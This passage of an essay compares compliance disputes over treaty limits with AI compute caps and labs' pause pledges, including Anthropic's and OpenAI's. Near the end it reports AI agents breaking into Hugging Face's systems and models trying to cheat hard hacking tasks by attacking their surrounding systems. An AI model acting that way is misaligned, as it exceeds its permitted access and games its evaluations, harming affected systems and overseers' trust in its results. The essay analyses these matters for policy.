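An official quoted in a press clipping from the CIA archive put the number of tests over the limit at 11, one of them perhaps as high as 300 kilotons. Eleven tests in eight or nine years is little more than one a year, a rate the understanding allowed if the breaches were slight and unintended. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that the charges were wrong because the estimates behind them did not properly allow for the difference in geology.

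The Office of Technology Assessment found that of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974, about 10 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the limit, because about half of all estimates for a 150-kiloton test will be too high. The official error at the time was a "factor of two", meaning that the true yield lay between half and double the estimate 95% of the time. With that error, a country that exploded 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92% chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more.

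The study also includes yield estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and others for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. They range from 140 to 176 kilotons and average 153, or 150 when surface waves are included for the two tests with usable data. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, had reported one of the six, on 14 September 1980, as between 320 and 640 kilotons, while Sykes and colleagues put it at 150. The uncorrected figure of 440 calculated above is well within the magazine's range, so a missing correction might explain the difference.

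These estimates do not prove that the Soviet Union complied. They depend on a correction of 0.35, which the seismologists had chosen partly to make two kinds of wave agree, and nobody had checked it against a Soviet test of known size. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan also grew markedly from about 1978. That might have been cheating, or the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site. The Office of Technology Assessment found a better reason to doubt the charge in Moscow's offer to let Americans measure explosions at the Kazakhstan site. Those measurements would also have made estimates of past Soviet tests more accurate, so the offer would have been a considerable risk for a government that had cheated.

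### How much error was acceptable

The United States tightened its standard for adequate verification although the limit stayed the same. In 1974 the government accepted an error equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 on the later definition. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, which was the claimed accuracy of a system it was promoting. The table applies the rule used earlier for "clearly" to these figures. Under that rule, a party exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of being falsely accused.

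| Error factor | Whose figure it was | Reading needed for a clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Accepted as adequate in 1974 | 324 kilotons |
| 2 | Official US figure in the 1980s | 268 kilotons |
| 1.5 | What most seismologists thought newer methods could reach | 211 kilotons |
| 1.3 | On-site measurement, or seismic methods at a calibrated site | 187 kilotons |

The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar figure by comparing the treaty to a speed limit. Police in a 55-mile-an-hour zone ticket drivers measured at 65 but not at 58. By the same reasoning, a reading of 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. Under the 1974 standard, even a reading of 300 kilotons would not have clearly shown one.

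A violator cannot rely on random measurement error to hide a test over the limit, because it cannot choose which way the error will go. The Defense Department told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, which made it sound as if a large error would let a country cheat. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, however, a 300-kiloton test has about a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, and the chance of three such tests in a row all doing so is about 1 in 64,000.

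Systematic errors are more dangerous because they affect every reading in the same way. If the Americans had overcorrected for the Kazakh rock, and the Soviet Union had known it, every Soviet test could have somewhat exceeded the limit without appearing to. Compute inspectors would face the same problem when estimating utilisation. If they assumed 40% while a developer's software reached 50%, the developer could exceed the cap by a quarter in every run without appearing to.

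### The experiment of 1988 and the new protocol

Calibration could reduce the systematic error. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, using instruments at the site and seismometers far away. The American on-site system, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the yield from the wave's speed. Seismologists could then use a test of known yield to check their correction for the local rock, and apply the result to other tests nearby.

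The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX, so foreign teams would not need to attend every large test. The US government still wanted to use CORRTEX, which measured yield on site. Under a protocol agreed in June 1990, each side could use the on-site method for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the treaty's limit, and send inspectors to any test above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of it. The treaty entered into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

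A compute agreement could borrow the idea of a calibration shot. The developer would train a model of known design for a few hours on declared chips. Inspectors would be present and would compare the FLOP with their power and network readings. But software can change between training runs, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one test to the next. A developer could run the calibration with slow code and the real training with fast code, so inspectors would have to repeat the exercise at times they chose and check that the code was the same.

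### Cruisers and battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. Carriers could displace up to 27,000 tons, though each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons, according to the treaty text at ibiblio. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

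The parties measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. Each navy calculated the figure for its own ships, and no foreign inspector could check it. The definitions were also open to some interpretation. The treaty allowed navies to add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and underwater attack. The US Navy relied on this allowance when it listed two converted carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, at 33,000 tons although they displaced about 36,000.

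The cruiser limit had an unintended effect. *Treaty Cruiser* explains that the US Navy had already decided that nothing smaller than 10,000 tons was worth building for the Pacific, so the limit became both the largest and the smallest size for a new cruiser. Competition moved from battleships to cruisers. A compute cap would probably lead developers to plan training runs close to the cap in the same way, which would make disputes over measurement more common.

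The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of each navy's cruisers. The United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The treaty text at the National Library of New Zealand defines heavy cruisers as those with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami class as light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns. It declared the ships at 8,500 tons, well below their actual displacement, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaty expired.

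Other ships exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Japan's Myōkō class was about a tenth over, partly because the builders had lost control of the weight, and Italy's Zara class was at least 15% over. When one of the Italian ships, the Gorizia, had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British could see that she was too heavy. The treaty provided no penalty, and Italy was not punished. The extra weight did not give the Zaras a decisive advantage. British battleships sank two of the four in a few minutes at Matapan in 1941, and destroyers finished off a third that night.

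France openly exceeded its limit on total battleship tonnage. According to exl.pages.dev's *Washington Naval Treaty*, it laid down the Jean Bart in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired, putting France another 35,000 tons over the limit. Britain objected, and France replied that the British had themselves undermined the system by making a separate naval agreement with Germany.

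Japan's withdrawal ended the treaties, not these excesses. Japan resented its smaller allowance and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then Italy was also building battleships about 15% over the 35,000-ton limit. These breaches were larger than those of the overweight cruisers, and nobody had measured or stopped them.

### A missile 20 kilometres below the line

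The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode until its fuel ran out. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy their existing missiles. On-site inspections ended in 2001, and after that each government relied on its own intelligence.

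Russia may have begun testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, as early as 2008, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*. Washington raised the matter from 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. In the American account, given in ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, Russia denied wrongdoing, asked for details that would have shown how the United States had found out, and acknowledged the missile only after Washington had published its designation. In Coats's view, Russia disguised the breach by first testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then testing it from a mobile launcher at under 500 kilometres.

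*Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (The Diplomat, 2019) reports that in January 2019 Russia showed journalists the launcher and canister of its 9M729 missile, but not the missile itself. General Mikhail Matveyevsky gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, 4% below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit and 10 kilometres less than the range of the older 9M728. The 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer, which Russia attributed to a larger warhead and a different guidance system. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) reports that the two missiles' fuel tanks and engines were virtually identical in the diagram on display. Foreign visitors could not have confirmed the range even if they had seen the missile, because range depends on the fuel inside and on how the missile flies.

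The display came too late to change the US decision to leave the treaty. Trump had announced the decision in October 2018, and Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said Washington had made clear that it was final, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave formal notice and both countries suspended the treaty. It lapsed six months later, according to *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces*.

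This was probably a large violation. Western estimates put the missile's range at around 2,000 kilometres or more, four times the lower bound. But a party accused of a large breach can declare a figure just inside the limit, and the accuser must then either reveal its sources or ask others to take its word. The United States detected the missile and persuaded its allies, but it never had evidence that an outsider could check. The same impasse would arise if a developer declared a training run at 96% of the cap while foreign intelligence agencies estimated it at four times the cap, unless inspectors had a right to see the logs.

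### Heavy water and enriched uranium in Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 set several limits and had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the quantities on site. Iran could hold up to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. The deal also capped its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country produce plutonium, at 130 tonnes, a figure based on Iran's estimated needs. Iran could sell any excess.

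Iran exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water twice in 2016. Its stock was 130.9 tonnes in February, 0.7% over the limit, and 130.1 tonnes when the IAEA (2016) verified it on 8 November, less than 0.1% over. Iran announced that it would export five tonnes. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, told its board that such situations "should be avoided in future in order to maintain international confidence", according to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016). By early 2017 the stock inside Iran had fallen to 124 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran*.

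Observers disagreed about how serious the breach was. Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, called the 130 tonnes a "soft limit". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* found no excuse for it, since Iran had gone on producing heavy water for two weeks after reaching the cap and could have diluted the surplus in a river. The institute's next report, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, raised the more substantial question of whether the cap also covered 11 tonnes that Iran owned but stored abroad. The institute thought it did, which put Iran's total at 135.2 tonnes. This dispute was about which heavy water counted toward the cap rather than how it was measured, and it involved fifty times as much heavy water as the previous one.

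The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From July 2019 Iran deliberately broke the limits in steps, first the 300-kilogram limit and a week later the 3.67% limit. Euronews' *Iran breaches another nuclear deal cap on heavy water stock* (2019) reports that in November Iran told the IAEA it had again passed 130 tonnes of heavy water, and that inspectors measured 131.5. The excess was hardly larger than in 2016, but Press TV's *Iran accumulates slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water* (2019), from Iranian state media, presented it as another reduction of Iran's commitments in response to the American withdrawal. What Iran did after each excess was therefore a better guide to its intentions than the size of the excess. It shipped the surplus out in 2016, but after 2019 it moved further beyond the limits, and by 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium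 enriched to 60%.

### The 30-day clock

The deal's designers expected that Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions, so they let the old ones return without a new vote. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution and so ensure that the sanctions returned, according to Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran*. Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025) adds that the notifying state could halt the process by reporting that the matter was resolved, and that the sanctions would not apply retroactively.

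On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran, calling its violations "clear and deliberate" (Arms Control Association, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). They had offered to delay this step if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to the IAEA and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed (The Independent, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*, 2025). A week later, nine members voted against a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions, including an arms embargo and a ban on uranium enrichment, returned on 28 September (Nichols, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, 2025).

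The mechanism worked on schedule, but Iran rejected the result. It argued that the three countries had in effect abandoned the deal themselves and had skipped its dispute procedure, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025) reports that foreign minister Abbas Araghchi also cited a precedent from 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the mechanism two years after leaving the deal and the UN Secretariat declined to restore the sanctions because the Council was divided. A drafter should therefore specify who may trigger such a mechanism and whether a party that has stopped complying loses that right.

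The 30 days were also the shortest part of the process. More than six years passed between Iran's first open breaches and the return of sanctions, and during that time Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Under a compute limit, even 30 days could be too long, because 100,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

A snapback would also work differently with only two parties. In the Security Council, nine of fifteen members and all five veto holders had to agree before sanctions relief could continue. If a US-Chinese council needed consensus to stop a snapback, either country could end the agreement's benefits alone by making an accusation, so the clause would bind each country only while it believed the other was complying.

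### When tolerance held a limit and when it didn't

| Limit | Size of the excess | Marginal or open | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton tests | Disputed; most readings near the limit | Marginal, if real | Charges, then better measurement; the limit held |
| 10,000-ton cruisers | Roughly 10% to 20% | Marginal and concealed | No penalty; larger excesses in later ships |
| 500-kilometre missiles | None, or about fourfold | Concealed and probably large | US withdrawal and the end of the treaty |
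| 130 tonnes of heavy water, 2016 | Under 1% | Marginal and reported | Iran exported the surplus |
| Uranium limits from 2019 | Growing each year | Open | UN sanctions after six years |

In these cases, no limit collapsed because a party slightly exceeded it. The agreements ended when a government decided it no longer wanted them, as Japan did in 1934 and the United States did in 2018. This supports some tolerance for small excesses, though there are only five cases and each had many causes.

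Tolerating small excesses seems to have done more harm when no one tracked them. The IAEA reported an excess of a tenth of a tonne to its members within days, and the test ban understanding let either side demand consultations about any slight breach. The naval treaties had nothing comparable, and the excesses grew, though the lack of inspections may not be the only reason, since navies may also have been preparing for the treaties to end. A compute agreement could require similar reporting and explanation with a clause such as "A measured excess of up to 25% is not a violation, but inspectors shall report it to all parties, and the developer shall explain it within 14 days." The agreement would also need to cap the number of such excesses each year.

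An AI agreement should not copy the allowance for accidental breaches of limits on nuclear test yields. Bomb designers can exceed a yield limit by accident because they learn the yield only after the explosion. A developer can hardly exceed a FLOP cap by accident, so the cap's tolerance only has to cover inspectors' measurement error.

### Where compute differs

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, so the United States and the Soviet Union each knew when and where the other had tested a large weapon, and argued only about its size. Inspectors with access to the chips and logs could probably estimate the size of a secret training run better than seismologists could estimate a test's yield in 1984, but they would first have to find the run, which produces no comparable signal.

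The earlier limits also kept most of their meaning over time. Designers found ways to improve warheads and cruisers without exceeding the numbers, and the test ban didn't reduce the number of tests. But a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1976. By contrast, if training methods become three times more efficient each year, a fixed FLOP cap would come to permit the equivalent of almost five million times as much compute over fourteen years, a far larger change than any treaty with a fixed number has had to withstand.

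Less was also at stake in a small violation of the earlier treaties. Each superpower already had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a 170-kiloton test. A government that expects the next AI model to decide which country wins the AI race has less reason to forgive a small excess. A private company may also have exceeded the limit without the government's knowledge, which was hardly possible with a cruiser.

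Finally, the parties could undo most breaches of the earlier treaties. Iran shipped its surplus heavy water abroad, and a navy could have scrapped an overweight cruiser or removed some of its guns. A developer that has trained a forbidden model can delete it in front of inspectors, but the parameters of a model the size of Llama 3.1 fit on a single portable drive, and nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

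## Conditional orders and pledges of restraint that gave way

The treaty limits on warships, missiles and heavy water were numerical, so someone could at least try to measure whether they had been exceeded. An order such as "do not fire unless attacked" depends on someone deciding whether an attack has begun, and that person is often the one who wants to fire.

### German submarines and passenger liners

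Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning in February 1915. On 7 May a submarine sank the British liner Lusitania and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. The German government wanted the United States to stay neutral, so in early June the Kaiser ordered his submarines to spare large passenger liners, including enemy ones. His government kept the order secret, so the United States could not hold Germany to it.

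On 19 August the submarine U-24 torpedoed the liner Arabic off Ireland without warning, killing 44 people, including Americans. The submarine's commander, Rudolf Schneider, had been attacking another steamer when the Arabic appeared, and he said he was convinced she meant to ram him. He had some reason to fear this, because the British Admiralty had told merchant captains to steer towards submarines. But the Arabic's officers swore that they had not tried to ram the submarine.

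On 1 September Germany publicly promised not to sink liners without warning and without safety for non-combatants, "provided that the liners do not try to escape or offer resistance". In October its ambassador, Count Bernstorff, wrote to the State Department that Schneider had acted against his instructions and that Germany disavowed the attack. Bernstorff accepted that Schneider honestly believed the Arabic was about to ram him, and that the ship's officers denied this in good faith. He added that the orders were now so strict that a repetition was "considered out of the question".

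Germany's limits on submarine attacks failed again within six months. Under orders of March 1916, captains could sink enemy cargo ships in the war zone without warning but had to leave passenger steamers alone. On 24 March the submarine UB-29 torpedoed the Sussex, a French Channel ferry, and killed at least 50 people. The submarine's commander, Herbert Pustkuchen, reported a black ship with no flag and a stern like a warship's, which he took for a British minelayer. Germany first argued, based on his sketch of the ship he attacked, that he must have hit another ship. After American investigators found pieces of a German torpedo in the Sussex, Germany conceded that he had judged too hurriedly and said it had punished him, though he continued to command submarines until he died in 1917.

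Stricter wording could not have prevented every mistake of this kind. If captains misjudged only one passenger ship in 200, and the fleet met 300 in a year, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be 78%. Germany could have lowered the odds by forbidding attacks on any ship a captain had not positively identified, but that would have let many legitimate targets escape.

### Pledges tied to someone else's conduct

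In April 1916 President Wilson threatened to break off relations unless Germany stopped attacking passenger and cargo ships in this way. Germany gave in on 4 May, promising that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning and without saving lives, unless the ships tried to escape or resist. But Germany also expected the United States to make Britain respect international law at sea, by which it mainly meant ending the blockade. If that failed, Germany "must reserve to itself complete liberty of decision". Wilson accepted the promise but rejected the condition, replying that responsibility in such matters was "single, not joint; absolute, not relative". The two governments disagreed from the start about what Germany had promised, but neither had much reason to press the point as long as the attacks did not resume.

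The Sussex pledge mostly held for nine months. When submarines sank the British steamers Marina and Arabia without warning that autumn, Germany said its captains had taken them for troop transports, and Wilson did not carry out his threat.

The pledge ended because the German navy thought unrestricted submarine attacks could win the war. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the Admiralty Staff, calculated that they could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. Germany had just over 100 submarines ready for service by then, up from fewer than 40 when the campaign began. On 31 January 1917 it announced that unrestricted attacks would start the next day. The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war in April. Britain's blockade had given Germany grounds for leaving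 the pledge since the previous May, but Germany left only when it had enough submarines to expect to gain from doing so. Likewise, a country with too few chips for a large training run could promise not to attempt one, and the promise would not constrain it until it had more chips.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 rested on a similar condition. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of talks on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same. He would extend the halt year by year if the talks made progress towards an inspection system. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its offer, but he kept to the halt anyway. As far as is known, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then set off no nuclear weapons for almost 34 months.

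The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections to verify their pause in nuclear testing. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy in August 1961 that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly underground, but that there was no evidence it had. The United States also decided for itself what counted as a test. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments in which conventional explosives set off a very brief chain reaction, releasing less nuclear energy than half a pound of TNT. The United States classed them as safety research and kept them secret. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), a Los Alamos report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt, describes them. The experiments were militarily trivial compared with a full nuclear test, but the Soviet Union had no way to check that and had never agreed to the American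 definition.

The promises became looser. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce any tests beforehand. Khrushchev promised not to test unless the Western powers did so first. France, which belonged to NATO but had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet government cited the French tests and the tension over Berlin when it announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing. But it had waited eighteen months after the first French test, and Khrushchev had already told his scientists about the decision in July.

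The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and more than 50 further tests followed in about two months, one of them at 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within a fortnight but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, Kennedy said he knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He objected to the secret preparations as much as to the tests. A party to a compute agreement could similarly assemble chips, data and code while still complying, then announce that the condition for its restraint had lapsed.

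### The U-2 over Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet air-defence units on the island had orders to fire only if the Americans attacked. On 26 October 1962 their commander, General Issa Pliyev, told Moscow that he would use all his air defences if American aircraft struck Soviet positions, and Moscow approved. Soviet officers expected such a strike at any hour. The same day Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire on low-flying American planes.

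The next morning an unarmed U-2 reconnaissance plane flew over Cuba for more than an hour. Two of Pliyev's deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, saw that it would soon leave with photographs of their positions. Garbuz later said they tried to reach Pliyev, failed, and gave the order themselves. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, reported to Khrushchev that the unit had shot down the U-2 to keep its photographs from reaching the United States. He did not say that the plane had attacked or seemed about to. The generals had therefore replaced the condition in their orders with one that made military sense to them, since photographs could guide an air strike. Malinovsky sent them only a mild rebuke for acting too hastily while an agreement was taking shape. He also forbade further use of the missiles and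 grounded the Soviet fighters. Khrushchev wrote to Castro as if the Cubans had shot down the plane.

Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb the launch site if it shot down a U-2. When a U-2 was shot down, they could not tell whether Moscow had decided to escalate, and several urged him to order the strike, but Kennedy waited. That evening his brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador that American planes would shoot back if anyone fired on them again, and the crisis ended the next day. An automatic response would have punished Khrushchev for an attack he had not ordered, while he was looking for a way to end the crisis.

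### Protective reaction over North Vietnam

After the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968, it kept sending reconnaissance planes with armed escorts. The escorts could strike only in "protective reaction", after North Vietnamese guns or missile sites had fired at the planes or used radar to prepare to fire. General John Lavelle, who took command of the US Seventh Air Force in summer 1971, thought the rule had become dangerous. North Vietnam had linked its long-range radars to its missile sites, so a crew might get almost no warning before a launch. He reasoned that because the network tracked every plane over the country, the condition was always met.

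Between November 1971 and March 1972, Lavelle's aircraft flew about 147 sorties against targets that planners had chosen in advance. In January a crew reported that it had met no enemy reaction, and Lavelle replied that they could not report that. His staff passed this on, and one fighter wing began sending up official reports of enemy fire that had not occurred, while keeping an accurate set for Lavelle's headquarters. He later testified that he had not meant for anyone to falsify anything. From then on, his superiors could not tell from a report of enemy fire whether any had occurred.

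Lonnie Franks, a sergeant who had to fill in the false reports, exposed the practice by writing to his senator in February 1972. Neither the Pentagon's own checks nor North Vietnam's protests had done so. The Air Force sent its inspector general to investigate, removed Lavelle and retired him two ranks lower, as a major general. In June Nixon told a press conference that the strikes had not been authorised and that it was proper to relieve Lavelle.

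Nixon had loosened the rule himself. In *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007), Aloysius Casey and Patrick Casey published recordings of a meeting on 3 February 1972 at which he told the ambassador to South Vietnam that protective reaction should now include "preventive reaction" against missile sites. He didn't want anyone to talk about it. In June, before the press conference, he told Kissinger that he did not feel right about pushing Lavelle into this and then giving him "a bad rap". Lavelle had also said that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, encouraged him in December to interpret the rules liberally.

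The tapes do not clear Lavelle completely. The strikes began three months before Nixon's remark. The remark also covered only missile sites, while some of Lavelle's targets were airfields and trucks. President Obama nominated him in 2010 for a posthumous return to four-star rank, but the Senate did not confirm the nomination. Still, Washington could not reasonably expect strict obedience to a written rule while its leaders were privately asking for the rule to be followed less strictly.

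### Where restraint held

Conditional restraint sometimes works, though failures leave more records than successes do. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany both hoped to restrain in the Second World War. Restraint broke down in submarine attacks on merchant ships and in the bombing of cities, but it held for poison gas.

All three had incidents that could have ended restraint. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, the German submarine U-30 sank the liner Athenia, although Hitler had ordered submarines to follow the rules on merchant ships. Its commander said he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser. Germany denied responsibility, and the navy had the submarine's log altered. Over the next year Germany removed the restrictions step by step. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London against orders, apparently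 by mistake, and the British bombed Berlin the next night.

In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari blew up an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard-gas bombs. The gas injured more than 600 people and killed over 80, but neither side used the incident as a reason to begin gas warfare. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff to study drenching German cities with gas, and the military planners advised against it.

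Legro attributes the difference to what each military organisation saw as its purpose. The German navy thought its submarines were mainly for sinking merchant ships, so its officers kept asking for looser rules and treated incidents as reasons to grant them. Britain's bomber force felt the same about striking enemy cities. Neither army had built its plans around gas, and few officers wanted to. Fear of retaliation, the usual rival explanation, surely mattered for gas, but both governments bombed cities despite fearing retaliation against their own.

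Legro studied only two countries and three kinds of weapon, so he cannot show that his explanation holds generally. If it does, compute limits would be harder to keep than limits on things developers have little wish to do, because training stronger models is these companies' main purpose.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted models into safety levels and listed the precautions each level required. A model reached level 3, for instance, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company committed to pausing development or delaying release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those precautions. The commitment covered gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. Anthropic itself tested the models, decided which level each had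 reached and judged whether its precautions were good enough.

The promise was never unconditional. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading toward global catastrophe. The second version broadened this considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its precautions if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people outside the company believed that the promise was firm.

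The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other relaxations. In October 2024 the company doubled the longest interval between full evaluations, from three months to six, and dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin in its tests. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop, in the same month it first activated level 3 safeguards. Anthropic explained each change, and some of its reasons are persuasive, for example that a three-month cycle left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But it relaxed rules it had set for itself, without anyone else's consent.

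Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

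The condition had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but, as Righetti argues about such tests, the results did not prove that the models were dangerous. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these doubtful cases, which counts in its favour. But ambiguous results were much less useful for persuading other companies and governments to act, which Anthropic had hoped to do when a model crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions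 or a pause.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays, but they depend on what competitors do. It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and believes its own lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. That is probably the most common situation in a race, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

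Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had presented the old promise. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that Anthropic had made it easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to laboratories' promises. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed Anthropic believed it had to "shift into triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

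Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest change over a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also welcome the risk reports Anthropic now publishes every three to six months. Their defence of the company is fair, but it implies that the original promise would have failed when it was needed. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

### OpenAI's two pauses

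OpenAI stopped some training in 2026. On 7 August it said it would slow work on Astra, then unreleased, until it had the safeguards its own safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In July, some of the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though Astra was not among them.

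On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment (models behaving as intended). OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It named no outside body that had approved the restart. It did publish encouraging results from some tests of Astra. When researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, which could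 behave differently after more training.

Two companies facing similar risks reached different conclusions that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no common test for comparing them.

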